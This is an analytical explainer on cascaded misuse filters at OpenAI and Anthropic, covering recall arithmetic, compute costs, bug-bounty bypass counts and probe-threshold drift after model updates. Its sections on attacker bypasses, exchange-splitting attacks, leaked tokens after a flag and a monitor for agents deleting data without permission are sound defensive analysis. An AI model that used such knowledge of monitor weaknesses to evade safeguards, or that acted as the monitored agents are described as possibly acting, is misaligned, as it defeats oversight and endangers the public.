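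### Multiplying the two recalls

The product rule for cascades gives

0.960 × 0.838 = 0.804

or about 80%. This is a fair estimate of system recall only if the topic classifier catches harmful biology as often as biology in general, and the monitor does as well on escalated harmful content as it did in its test. Neither is certain. An open request for a biological weapon is obviously about biology, so the topic classifier may catch more than 96% of those. It may catch fewer requests that hide their subject. The difficulty of the monitor's test probably makes the 80% too low for typical harmful content.

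Overlap between the two models' mistakes is a smaller source of error than the choice of test content. Suppose both recalls had been measured on the same harmful messages. In the worst case, the monitor would have caught every message that the topic classifier missed, and system recall would be 83.8 − 4.0 = 79.8%. In the best case, the monitor would have missed all of those messages too, and system recall would be 83.8%. The product of the two recalls is therefore within four points of the true value for that set of messages.

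For GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, OpenAI measured the whole system directly, so no multiplication is needed.

| Recall of the whole system | Prompts | Replies | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The test combined synthetic examples, difficult cases from real traffic, and conversations that OpenAI's investigators wanted the system to catch. It differs from the 2025 tests, so the rise from 80% to 94.8% does not show that the system improved.

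OpenAI does not define "overall". It may count a conversation as caught if the system flagged the prompt, the reply or both. If every test conversation had both a prompt and a reply and the misses were independent, overall recall would be 98.7% for biology and 94.9% for cybersecurity. The reported figures are lower, which suggests that when the system misses a prompt, it is more likely to miss the reply too. In cybersecurity, checking prompts as well as replies adds less than one percentage point to recall.

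### Choosing topic over harm

A small classifier can recognize biology with high recall because the vocabulary usually makes the subject clear. A reasoning model can then make the harder judgment of whether a message is harmful. A question about growing a virus, for example, may come from a vaccine researcher or from someone planning an attack, and the difference may depend on small details or earlier messages. The first stage of Anthropic's production cascade instead screens for harm itself.

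Filtering by topic also makes the rules easier to change, because the topic classifier can stay the same when OpenAI changes which biology content it permits. Vetted research organizations can likewise get a more permissive second stage. Under the access program that OpenAI planned in 2025, they would receive detailed answers to dual-use questions, but the system would still block weaponization.

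The drawback is that almost every legitimate biology question goes to the reasoning monitor. OpenAI's 2025 cards do not give the escalation rate, but it follows from recall, precision and the share of traffic that concerns biology, b:

e = b × recall / precision = b × 0.960 / 0.737 ≈ 1.3b

This assumes that biology was as common in the test as in real traffic. If 2% of a million messages concern biology, the topic classifier escalates about 26,000 messages, of which nearly 7,000 are about something else. Escalating only 2.6% of messages avoids most of the second stage's compute. But if 20 of the million messages are harmful, more than 99.9% of the second checks are of harmless messages.

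The number of wrongly blocked messages then depends on the reasoning monitor's false-positive rate on ordinary biology, which is also missing from the 2025 cards. Assuming a rate of 1%, the system would block about 260 harmless messages. With a recall of 80%, it would also block 16 harmful ones. OpenAI acknowledges that favoring recall will sometimes block safe uses.

A topic filter saves little when the topic is common. If 60% of a laboratory assistant's messages concerned biology, the classifier would escalate at least 58% of its traffic. Topic filters also work only for harms with a recognizable subject. Fraud, harassment and manipulation can occur in conversations about almost anything, so no single topic would narrow the search.

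OpenAI uses the same arrangement for self-harm, and its GPT-5.5 system card (2026) describes a version for cybersecurity. Cybersecurity is a less distinct subject than biology because ordinary programming often involves security. This may partly explain the lower recall for cybersecurity, but the GPT-5.6 results don't show which stage missed the harmful content.

### The reasoning model and its compute

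Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal tool for this kind of review, takes the written policy as input along with the content. Most classifiers learn a policy indirectly, from examples that people have labeled under it. Engineers can change a rule for Safety Reasoner by editing the policy, which takes less time than retraining a classifier. OpenAI trained the tool with reinforcement learning, rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts.

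OpenAI released an open version, gpt-oss-safeguard, in sizes of about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares them with Safety Reasoner and the general reasoning model gpt-5-thinking.

| Model | Correct on every policy | F1, OpenAI moderation | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8 | 81.3 |
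| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8 | 81.0 |

The percentages in the first column look low because each model applied several policies at once and got credit only if all its verdicts were right. With five policies and independent errors, 52% would mean about 88% accuracy per policy. OpenAI does not say how many policies it used. The smaller open model matches the larger one on the two public tests, so it is the better choice for screening at scale. None of these tests measures how well the models judge dangerous biology.

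Reasoning from a policy is flexible, but OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. It suggests training such a classifier for more complex risks. To save time and compute, OpenAI runs smaller classifiers before Safety Reasoner.

Safety reasoning's highest reported share of total compute is 16%, which adds 19% to all other computation. This figure does not isolate the compute used by the biology safeguard, because OpenAI does not name the launches and Safety Reasoner also checks generated images and video step by step. The share may fall after a launch, since the company often starts with strict policies and relatively heavy use of Safety Reasoner, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks.

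The 2025 accounts also omit the compute and time per check for each stage, so readers cannot use the cascade formulas to calculate the system's total compute or average delay. The accounts don't include the sizes of the test sets, so the uncertainty in the recall figures is unknown. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports recall for the monitoring system as a whole, but not its precision or separate results for the two stages.

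### Adding activation classifiers

With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read the guarded model's activations. In the two larger models, Sol and Terra, they run alongside an updated version of the earlier topic classifier, and content flagged by any of these classifiers goes to the reasoning monitor. The smallest model, Luna, has only the updated topic classifier. OpenAI trains and tunes the activation classifiers separately for each model.

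Escalating content when any classifier flags it can only raise the first stage's recall. If one classifier misses 4% of biology content and another catches half of what it misses, the combined recall is 98%. The escalation rate also rises, because each classifier adds its own false alarms. OpenAI has not said how large either effect was in GPT-5.6.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same two-stage design, again with both kinds of topic classifier. GPT-6 Sol and Luna use the safeguards from GPT-5.6. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested Astra with safeguards in place. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% and allowed 99%.

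These rates include refusals by the guarded model as well as blocks by the monitor, so they do not measure the cascade alone. Astra also refused more in OpenAI's tests without the monitor, which could account for much of the change. The 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol is far below the 94.8% in OpenAI's test of the monitors, probably in part because SecureBio and OpenAI differ on where acceptable help becomes dangerous.

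### Checks that run after the reply has begun

A reasoning model can be slow enough that users would notice the delay if every reply had to wait for its check. OpenAI uses several arrangements that balance this delay against the risk of showing harmful text. In the GPT-5 API, OpenAI may withhold all output from previously flagged users until the check is finished. In other cases, the monitor may run while the model is writing and interrupt the reply if it finds harmful information.

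GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra add a pause for higher-risk uses. If the activation classifiers detect a pattern that suggests harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check runs, then either blocks the reply or resumes sending it.

Suppose the guarded model writes 50 tokens per second, a reply has 500 tokens, and a check takes 3 seconds. If the system withholds the whole reply until a check at the end, the user waits 13 seconds for the first word. If the check runs alongside the writing, it adds no wait, but the user can see 150 more tokens before the system stops a harmful reply. If the system instead pauses a reply when the classifiers flag it, the user sees no further text until the check is done, and only flagged replies are delayed by 3 seconds. The user can still see text sent before the classifiers react, so the pause's effectiveness depends on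 how early they detect the problem.

OpenAI warned that even when ChatGPT agent's final answer is blocked, forbidden biological information could appear briefly in a summary of the model's reasoning or in its record of actions. The company judged that such fragments were unlikely to be detailed enough to cause harm.

The risk is greater when the agent can act. GPT-6 Astra has a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning and actions as the agent works, checking for misaligned behavior such as deleting data without permission. The monitor can pause or end a conversation, but OpenAI acknowledges that harmful actions can occur first. For some programming requests without a lasting conversation identifier, the monitor can send an alert but cannot automatically pause the work.

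## Anthropic's production cascade

Like OpenAI's system, Anthropic's cascade sends a small share of traffic to a language model, but its first stage looks for harmful content instead of a topic. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, published at ICLR 2026, compares four successive systems that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The last system uses 3.5% of the first one's compute and refuses fewer requests. Paid attackers also found fewer serious weaknesses in it per attempt, but the counts are too small to rank the systems.

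| System | How it works | Relative compute | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | One reads the prompt, another reads the reply | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | One reads the prompt and reply together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | A small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system | A probe, then the probe and a classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.050% |

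The compute figures are relative to the first system's classifiers, not to the guarded model. Anthropic estimates that the production system would add about 1% to the compute for Claude Opus 4. The percentage would be higher for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the less expensive model that the system guarded in testing.

### Separate classifiers and the 0.38% figure

The first system follows the design in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025). The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules describing permitted and forbidden content. A language model writes training examples for each rule, and the researchers translate and reword them to add variety. To change what the classifiers block, engineers edit the rules and generate new examples.

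One classifier checks the prompt, and another checks the reply as the guarded model generates it. At every token, the second classifier estimates the chance that the complete reply will be harmful, and the system stops the reply if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Sharma and colleagues tested each part on a sample of prompts from people trying to get past the filter. The attacks succeeded 14% of the time with only the guarded model's safety training, 2% with the prompt classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers.

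The 2025 study gives three very different refusal rates for traffic on Claude.ai:

| Version | Forbidden content | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype that people attacked | All four kinds of weapon | About 44% of traffic |
| Improved classifiers | All four kinds of weapon | About 1.74% of traffic |
| Improved classifiers | Chemical weapons only | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |

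The 0.38% comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. It isn't directly comparable with the production system's 0.05%, although Anthropic describes the change as an 87% drop. The 0.38% is an increase over the guarded model's own refusals, for a filter that covered only chemical weapons, while the 0.05% is the share of all queries that a broader filter flagged. The table's 0.073% is a better baseline because it comes from Anthropic's later version of the same two-classifier design, which had the broader coverage. From that baseline, refusals fell by about a third.

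The paper defines the 0.05% as the share of all queries refused, including any harmful ones, so it is not a false-positive rate either, although Anthropic's summary describes it as the refusal rate on harmless queries. Cunningham and colleagues measured it in a month-long shadow deployment, in which the system scored live traffic without blocking anything. The other three rates come from the first week after each system's release. The production system would have refused about 140 more queries per million than the two-stage cascade, but this could be due to a difference in traffic.

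### One classifier for the whole exchange

Further testing revealed attacks that worked because the prompt and the reply each looked harmless when read alone. These attacks also made the guarded model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and 32% with another. Cunningham and colleagues caution that this wide range suggests attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

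Anthropic replaced its separate prompt and reply classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt. The existing prompt classifier could do this without special training. The system keeps the intermediate results for text it has already processed, so it only has to process the new tokens in each batch. Compute still rose by 50%, because the exchange classifier is larger than the model that previously read the replies.

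The refusal rate on production traffic fell by almost half, from 0.073% to 0.038%. Cunningham and colleagues had set both systems' thresholds to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Both systems refused a smaller share of Anthropic's own traffic, another example of a threshold producing different refusal rates on different benign text. The two systems also guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, whose users may ask different questions.

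### Where the two-stage cascade spent its compute

The third system adds a smaller exchange classifier as a first stage. Anthropic trained the second stage from Claude Haiku 4.5, its small commercial model at the time, and the first stage from an internal model about a third the size. The first stage's threshold was low enough to escalate the vast majority of known attacks, and it sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage.

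At these values, as calculated earlier, the first stage accounts for 77% of the total. In the table's units, that is about 21.4 of the 27.8, with 6.4 for the second stage. Running the second stage on all traffic would therefore use about 64. This makes it possible to estimate how much each change saved:

| Configuration | Relative compute |
|---|---|
| Original exchange classifier on all traffic | 150 |
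| Newer exchange classifier on all traffic | about 64 |
| Newer classifier behind a small first stage | 27.8 |
| Newer classifier behind a probe | 3.5 |

By this estimate, newer models and more efficient software together reduced compute by a factor of 2.3, and the small first stage reduced it by another 2.3. Cunningham and colleagues attribute a factor of 3 to the newer second-stage classifier alone, which would leave 1.8 for the first stage. By either estimate, the first stage roughly halved the compute, and much of the reported 5.4-fold reduction would have been possible without a cascade.

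The compute split also explains why a probe was attractive. The total could not fall below 21.4 even if the small classifier escalated nothing. Replacing that classifier with a probe, which needs almost no compute of its own, would reduce the total to 6.4 at the same escalation rate. The production probe escalates 5.5% of traffic, and 5.5% of 64 is 3.5, which matches the reported figure.

### A probe that scores the reply as it is written

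Anthropic's earlier probe experiments covered only prompts. The production probe also has to score an unfinished reply, without knowing how it will end. At each token t, it joins the activations from every layer of the guarded model into one long list, ψₜ, and computes

zₜ = w·ψₜ + b

This score, before conversion to a probability, is called a logit. On recorded attacks, the probe that used every layer had a lower attack success rate, about 1.4%, than probes that used fewer layers.

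During training, the probe averages the logits of 16 consecutive tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅)/16

The average keeps one misleading token from triggering a flag, as the rolling mean does in Google's study. A window of about 16 tokens worked better than shorter or longer ones. In use, the system replaces this average with a moving average like the one in Anthropic's earlier experiments.

The labels create another difficulty, because each one applies to a whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges have the same harmless opening, but only one goes on to become harmful. An ordinary loss would train the probe to assign the opening a 50% probability of harm, since half of the exchanges that begin this way have a harmful label. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this with a softmax-weighted loss:

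loss = Σₜ aₜ · cross-entropy(y, σ(z̄ₜ))

aₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

Here y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, and σ converts a logit to a probability. The weights aₜ add up to 1, and the positions that look most harmful get most of the weight. The constant τ controls how strongly the weights favor those positions, and Anthropic set it to 1.

For example, if the averaged logits at three positions are −4, −4 and 4, the softmax weights are about 0.0003, 0.0003 and 0.9993.

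| Label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.68 | 0.02 |
| Harmless | 1.35 | 4.02 |

If the exchange is harmful, equal weights penalize the probe for giving the first two positions low scores, even though the text there may be harmless. The softmax weights almost remove this penalty because the third position has a high score and gets most of the weight. The loss is still high if every position has a low score. If all three logits were −4, each weight would be a third and the loss would be 4.02.

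If the exchange is harmless, the softmax weights triple the penalty for the false peak. This suits a system that stops a reply at the first flag, because one false peak is enough to cut the reply short, however low the other scores are.

In the tests on recorded attacks, Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as blocked if the classifier flagged the exchange at any point, even if harmful text had already appeared. They acknowledge that this may underestimate how many attacks succeeded. The system must also stop the reply promptly. In the 2025 tests, a software fault let attackers receive up to 128 more tokens after a flag, so one attack at first seemed to have defeated the whole system.

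The recorded attacks were about 7,000 exchanges from people whose attempts Anthropic had not used for training. The probe performed better than the cascade's small first-stage classifier and almost as well as the larger Haiku classifier, but it flagged more benign science requests. Cunningham and colleagues shortened the exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens, so these results don't show how well the probe would work on the very long prompts on which several designs failed in Google's study.

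### Combining the two scores

If the production probe's score exceeds a threshold, a classifier trained from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange. The system then combines the two logits:

final score = 0.55·z(probe) + 0.45·z(classifier)

In the OpenAI and Google cascades, the second stage alone decides escalated cases. In Anthropic's cascade, the probe's score gets slightly more than half of the weight, so the classifier can reverse the probe's result only with a confident score. Suppose the final threshold is 0 and the probe's logit is 3. A classifier logit of −1 gives a final score of 1.2, and the system stops the exchange. A classifier logit of −5 gives −0.6, and the exchange continues.

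A simple model shows how much the combination gains when the two detectors make different mistakes. Suppose each logit contains a random error with a variance of 1, and the correlation between the errors is ρ. The variance of the combined error is

0.55² + 0.45² + 2·0.55·0.45·ρ = 0.505 + 0.495ρ

The variance falls by only 5% when the correlation is 0.9, but by 35% when it is 0.3. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier blocked many more recorded attacks than either did alone, while combining the two external classifiers helped only a little. This fits the lower correlation between probes and external classifiers noted earlier.

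Cunningham and colleagues chose each pair's weights on the same attacks they used to test it, which makes the results of these comparisons look slightly too good. The effect is probably small for the probe paired with the Haiku classifier, because equal weights worked almost as well.

The compute savings were larger in this test than in production. On the recorded attacks, a cascade of this kind blocked more attacks than the Haiku classifier did alone, using a hundredth of the compute. The production system uses about an eighteenth of the compute needed to run its second stage on all traffic, because it escalates 5.5% of exchanges. Of every million exchanges, about 55,000 go to the second stage and 500 are refused, or one in 110 of those escalated.

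As in other cascades, an attacker needs to get past only the first stage, but must keep the probe's score below the threshold for the whole exchange. Anthropic says a model's internal activations are much harder to manipulate than its output. In the production tests, unlike the earlier experiments, people attacked a system whose first stage was a probe, and they rarely succeeded.

### What the attack tests can show

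Anthropic offered rewards to people who could get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail of an answer from a model without safeguards. A method that got such answers to more than five of the questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

The table gives the number found in each system. The last column shows the 95% confidence interval for the rate, treating attempts as independent.

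| System | Vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per million | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1 to 32 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 3 to 21 |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 |

Cunningham and colleagues describe the production system as the most robust of the four, but its interval overlaps all the others. If it were as easy to break as the exchange classifier, it would do at least this well in the comparison about 55% of the time. If it were as easy to break as the separate classifiers, the chance would still be about 15%. The production system could also be weaker than the two-stage cascade, since the top of its interval is three times the cascade's measured rate.

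The evidence that reading the whole exchange helps is somewhat better. The three systems that do so had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, against 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers. A difference at least this large in their favor would occur by chance about 4% of the time. That calculation assumes the attempts are independent, but attackers learn from their failures, and a few skilled people may find most of the vulnerabilities.

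The tests also changed between systems. For the last two, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and raised the maximum reward to $35,000. It paid more for methods that worked on every question and less for those that worked on only some. Participants also received sample questions with scoring guides, and no longer needed credits to use the model. The guides and rewards probably made attacks more effective, while free access may have encouraged casual attempts, which would lower the rate. The net effect on the comparison is unknown.

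The time needed to find a vulnerability doesn't settle the ranking either. Participants reported taking an average of 33 hours to find each vulnerability in the two-stage cascade and 30 hours to find the only one in the production system. The most serious vulnerability in the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the production system had the longest minimum time of the four systems, but that minimum comes from a single vulnerability, and finding more could have lowered it.

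A universal method, one that gets a system to answer all the questions, is more dangerous because someone making a weapon would need help with many steps. Nobody in the program found a method that got the production system to answer all eight questions in half the detail an unguarded model gives. The paper makes a weaker claim about the two-stage cascade, that no method got it to answer all eight at a *similar* level of detail. Experts outside the program found universal methods against the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. The count of five does not include these methods.

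Anthropic's first classifiers are another example of an initial test proving little. In the 2025 study, an estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours attacking the prototype, and none found a universal method. Anthropic has since reported that a bug bounty, a program that pays people to report weaknesses, uncovered one against the first generation of classifiers.

Automated attacks may now be a more demanding test than human ones. According to an October 2026 update to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company compared an automated attacker with participants in its bug bounties on eight questions and three generations of production biology classifiers. The automated attacker beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. A low count of successful human attacks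 is therefore weak evidence of how well a filter would withstand a well-equipped group.

### The same design for cybersecurity

Anthropic has since used this kind of cascade against cyberattacks. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a probe screens all of Fable 5's traffic and escalates suspicious exchanges to a separate language model, which acts as a second classifier. The outputs of both classifiers together determine whether to block. In most products, a blocked request goes to a less capable model instead of ending in a refusal, so a false positive disrupts the user less.

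The cyber safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts on a benchmark for writing working software exploits, but only after 27 turns on average. An agent can therefore do a lot of work before the cascade stops it.

Results from tests of these safeguards depended heavily on the attackers. In a public competition, about 100,000 attempts produced no universal method of bypassing them and only two methods that worked on single tasks. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute found a method that worked on single cybersecurity questions within a few hours. After about two more days, it sometimes worked for several steps of an agent's task, but not reliably for whole tasks. The competition used a different model with very similar safeguards, and its participants could not automate their attacks through the API or go back to an earlier point after a block. Anthropic expects the classifiers to withstand several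 days of continuous attack by top experts, but not to be perfectly robust.

Fable 5 also shows that a cascade design does not guarantee a low refusal rate. Anthropic gave its classifiers a large "safety margin", so they block many requests that are probably benign in order to miss fewer harmful ones. In cybersecurity, they block a large fraction of low-risk requests that Anthropic would mostly prefer to allow. After researchers at Amazon reported a way around the filter, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it also flagged more benign requests during routine coding and debugging.

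Anthropic initially blocked almost every biology query to Fable 5. It then rewrote the constitution to describe benign uses in more detail, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, this reduced the number of biology-related requests sent to the less capable model by about 85% (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Professional research in fields such as virology and toxicology remained blocked. Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, kept its predecessor's biological safeguards.

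### Checks after the reply and gaps in coverage

Anthropic has added a slower check that runs after each reply. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the check, in which Claude receives a short instruction to assess the conversation it has just had. Like the suffix probe in Anthropic's earlier experiments, the check reuses the model's processing of the text, so the only extra computation is for the instruction and a few tokens of output.

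On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. That rate is 20 times the share of traffic that the 2025 production cascade refused, so it would be too high for blocking users, but it is more acceptable for selecting conversations to investigate. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

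Anthropic still considers its protections incomplete. On November 30, 2026, it announced a six-week delay to its next frontier model, partly to develop new protections (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

A filter must also run on all the traffic it is supposed to protect. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its biological-weapons classifiers had not run on 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The classifiers' recall on those exchanges was therefore zero, regardless of their test results.

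## What a model update does to a fixed threshold

An activation probe can run on every request and still stop working as intended after the guarded model is updated, because the new version produces different activations for the same prompt. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, replaced the model but kept the old probe and threshold. In 11 of their 18 tests, the false-positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half, while AUROC barely changed. A guard model that reads only the prompt's text avoids this problem because its score doesn't depend on which model answers.

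### Eighteen tests of sixteen updates

Each test starts with a linear probe trained on prompts labeled harmful or benign. Its input is the model's activations at one layer, averaged over the prompt's tokens and rescaled. Shire and Kim set the threshold T so that the probe flagged 1% of a separate set of benign prompts. They then switched to a later public version of the model, kept the probe, the rescaling and T unchanged, and rescored the same test prompts.

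The tests had two phases. The first covered seven updates in nine tests, since two of the updates were tested on a second dataset. Six of the seven updates replace a base model, which has only learned to continue text, with the chat model trained from it. The seventh replaces the Llama 3 base model with the Llama 3.1 base model. The second phase covered nine updates with one test each. Four are new releases of chat models, and five are successive steps in training a chat model.

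At the 1% threshold, the false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine first-phase tests and two of the nine second-phase tests. In one other second-phase test, it fell by at least half. The table gives examples.

| Update | Phase | Change in false-positive rate | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to chat | 1 | × 17.4 | 40% to 79% | 0.917 to 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat | 1 | × 6.8 | 41% to 68% | 0.920 to 0.921 |
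| Llama 3 to 3.1, base | 1 | × 3.2 | 42% to 57% | 0.916 to 0.916 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to first chat training | 2 | × 5.9 | 71% to 90% | 0.973 to 0.976 |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, chat | 2 | × 1.0 | 74% to 70% | 0.979 to 0.975 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 to v0.2, chat | 2 | × 0.055 | 74% to 37% | 0.978 to 0.973 |

The largest rise, in the first row, was from 1.01% to 15.12%. The table's 17.4 is slightly higher than their ratio because it averages the ratios from 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts. AUROC fell by 0.0058 in that test and changed by no more than that in any other. Four of the ten increases could have been less than twofold with a different split.

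The change was larger for harmless prompts that sound dangerous. At a middle layer of Mistral 7B, the probe flagged 48.0% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 5.3%.

The two phases don't show which kind of update is riskier, because they also differ in input format. In the first phase, both models receive the raw prompt. In the second, chat models receive it inside their usual chat template, and the probe averages only over the user's message. When Shire and Kim instead used the activations at the template's last token, no false-positive rate in the second phase doubled and three fell by at least half. Whether the rate rises or falls can therefore depend on which activations the probe uses. However, a concurrent study that they cite also found that updates to a chat-trained model move a threshold less than updates to a base model.

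A company's own safety training may cause more drift than other fine-tuning. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B for 25 steps on either safety data or general instructions. At the worst layer, the false-positive rate reached 21 times its target after safety training and 1.6 times after general training. They suggest that safety training moves benign prompts toward the side the probe classifies as harmful, but they ran each kind of training only once.

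All the models in the study have 9 billion parameters or fewer, so the size of the effect in large commercial models is unknown. The problem also occurs when the probe is a small neural network instead of a linear one, with the false-positive rate at least doubling in seven of the nine first-phase tests.

### Why AUROC misses the change

If an update raises every score by the same amount, AUROC does not change because the scores stay in the same order, but more benign prompts reach the threshold. Here is an invented example with five benign prompts, three harmful ones and a threshold of 1.5.

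| | Benign scores | Harmful scores | AUROC | Benign flagged | Harmful flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | −3, −2, −1, 0, 1 | 0.5, 2, 3 | 0.93 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 3 |
| Every score rises by 2 | −1, 0, 1, 2, 3 | 2.5, 4, 5 | 0.93 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 3 |
| Every score falls by 2 | −5, −4, −3, −2, −1 | −1.5, 0, 1 | 0.93 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 3 |

In each row, the harmful prompt scores higher than the benign one in 14 of the 15 harmful-benign pairs, so AUROC is 14/15.

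A probe can therefore pass a check based on AUROC even though its threshold no longer works. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, counts a probe as stale if its AUROC falls by at least 0.05 or ends below 0.70. None of Shire and Kim's 18 tests meets either condition. Duan's check instead detects when a probe gets worse at ranking prompts. In Duan's own tests, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases after fine-tuning, depending on the method. After quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision, it fell that much in fewer than 4% of cases. This suggests that quantization rarely does much harm to the ranking of prompts, but it doesn't show that a fixed threshold would keep its false-positive rate.

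In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) applied probes trained on four base models to versions that had since learned from a stronger model's written reasoning. On OR-Bench, AUROC changed by between −0.015 and +0.042, which suggests the probes were reusable. But at their default threshold, they flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless prompts that sound dangerous, compared with 29% to 42% on the base models.

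### Estimating the new false-positive rate

Most of the drift in Shire and Kim's tests comes from changes in two properties of the benign scores: their mean μ and their standard deviation σ, which measures how widely they spread. The two-moment model converts each old score to

new score = μ₁ + (old score − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

where 0 marks values before the update and 1 marks values after it. The share of converted scores at or above T is the modeled false-positive rate.

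Small changes in the mean or spread of the scores have a large effect on how many a strict threshold flags. The next table assumes that benign scores follow a normal distribution and that T initially flags 1% of them.

| Change in mean | Change in spread | New false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% wider | 2.6% |
| Up by 1 standard deviation | None | 9.2% |
| Up by 1 standard deviation | 20% wider | 13.5% |
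| Up by 1.3 standard deviations | None | 15.2% |
| Down by 1 standard deviation | None | 0.04% |

Shire and Kim tested the model on seven layers for each of the nine second-phase updates. It matched the measured change to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of the 63 cases, but many of those were easy because the rate had barely changed. In the 22 cases where the rate had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the model matched 17, while a version that ignored the change in spread matched nine. The model can explain a change but not forecast it, because it needs the mean and spread of the test prompts' scores after the update.

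An operator can use the same idea as a check by scoring stored benign prompts with both versions of the model. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the estimated change in the false-positive rate is

[1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)]

The check raises an alarm if this ratio is at least 2 or at most 0.5. Across 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer in the first phase, it caught 92% of the cases where the rate had changed that much and cleared 90% of the rest. A check based on Duan's AUROC criteria caught 2% of the changed cases. But counting how many stored prompts reach T before and after the update caught 94% and cleared 89%, so the formula has little advantage over counting.

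### Resetting the threshold

The repair keeps the old probe and changes only T. The operator runs the stored benign prompts through the updated model, scores them with the probe, and sets T so that 1% of the scores reach it. With 1,000 stored prompts, this returned the average false-positive rate to between 0.98% and 1.02% in all nine first-phase tests.

A single reset is less precise than those averages suggest, because the new threshold depends on about ten high-scoring prompts. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a rule for the number of benign samples needed:

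n ≈ 4/(r²p)

Here p is the target false-positive rate and r is the relative error allowed with 95% confidence. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, r is about 0.63, so the true rate could be roughly 0.4% to 1.6%. Reducing the error to a tenth of the target takes 40,000 prompts.

Berlin's own method suits a filter with several thresholds. At each release, it converts the classifier's raw scores to a fixed scale on which 0.3 corresponds to a 1% false-positive rate and 0.5 to a 0.1% rate, so the thresholds for blocking and escalating can stay the same. Berlin tested the method on one credit card fraud detector, where a 1% target gave a 1.02% false-positive rate on new data, but did not test it across an actual model update.

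The reset requires the prompts themselves, because their old scores can't be used with a new model. It also requires access to the new model's activations at the same layer. The prompts must resemble the traffic for which the operator chose the false-positive target. In the concurrent study cited by Shire and Kim, benign text from a different population left the false-positive rate off target. The operator must also protect the stored prompts from tampering, because altered prompts can produce a threshold that misses most harmful requests.

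The reset doesn't restore recall to its level before the update. In the Mistral test with the largest rise, the probe caught 40% of harmful prompts before the update and 79% after it at the old threshold. Resetting T reduced recall to 35%, slightly below where it started. An operator needs labeled harmful prompts to notice this loss, because recall can't be measured on benign prompts.

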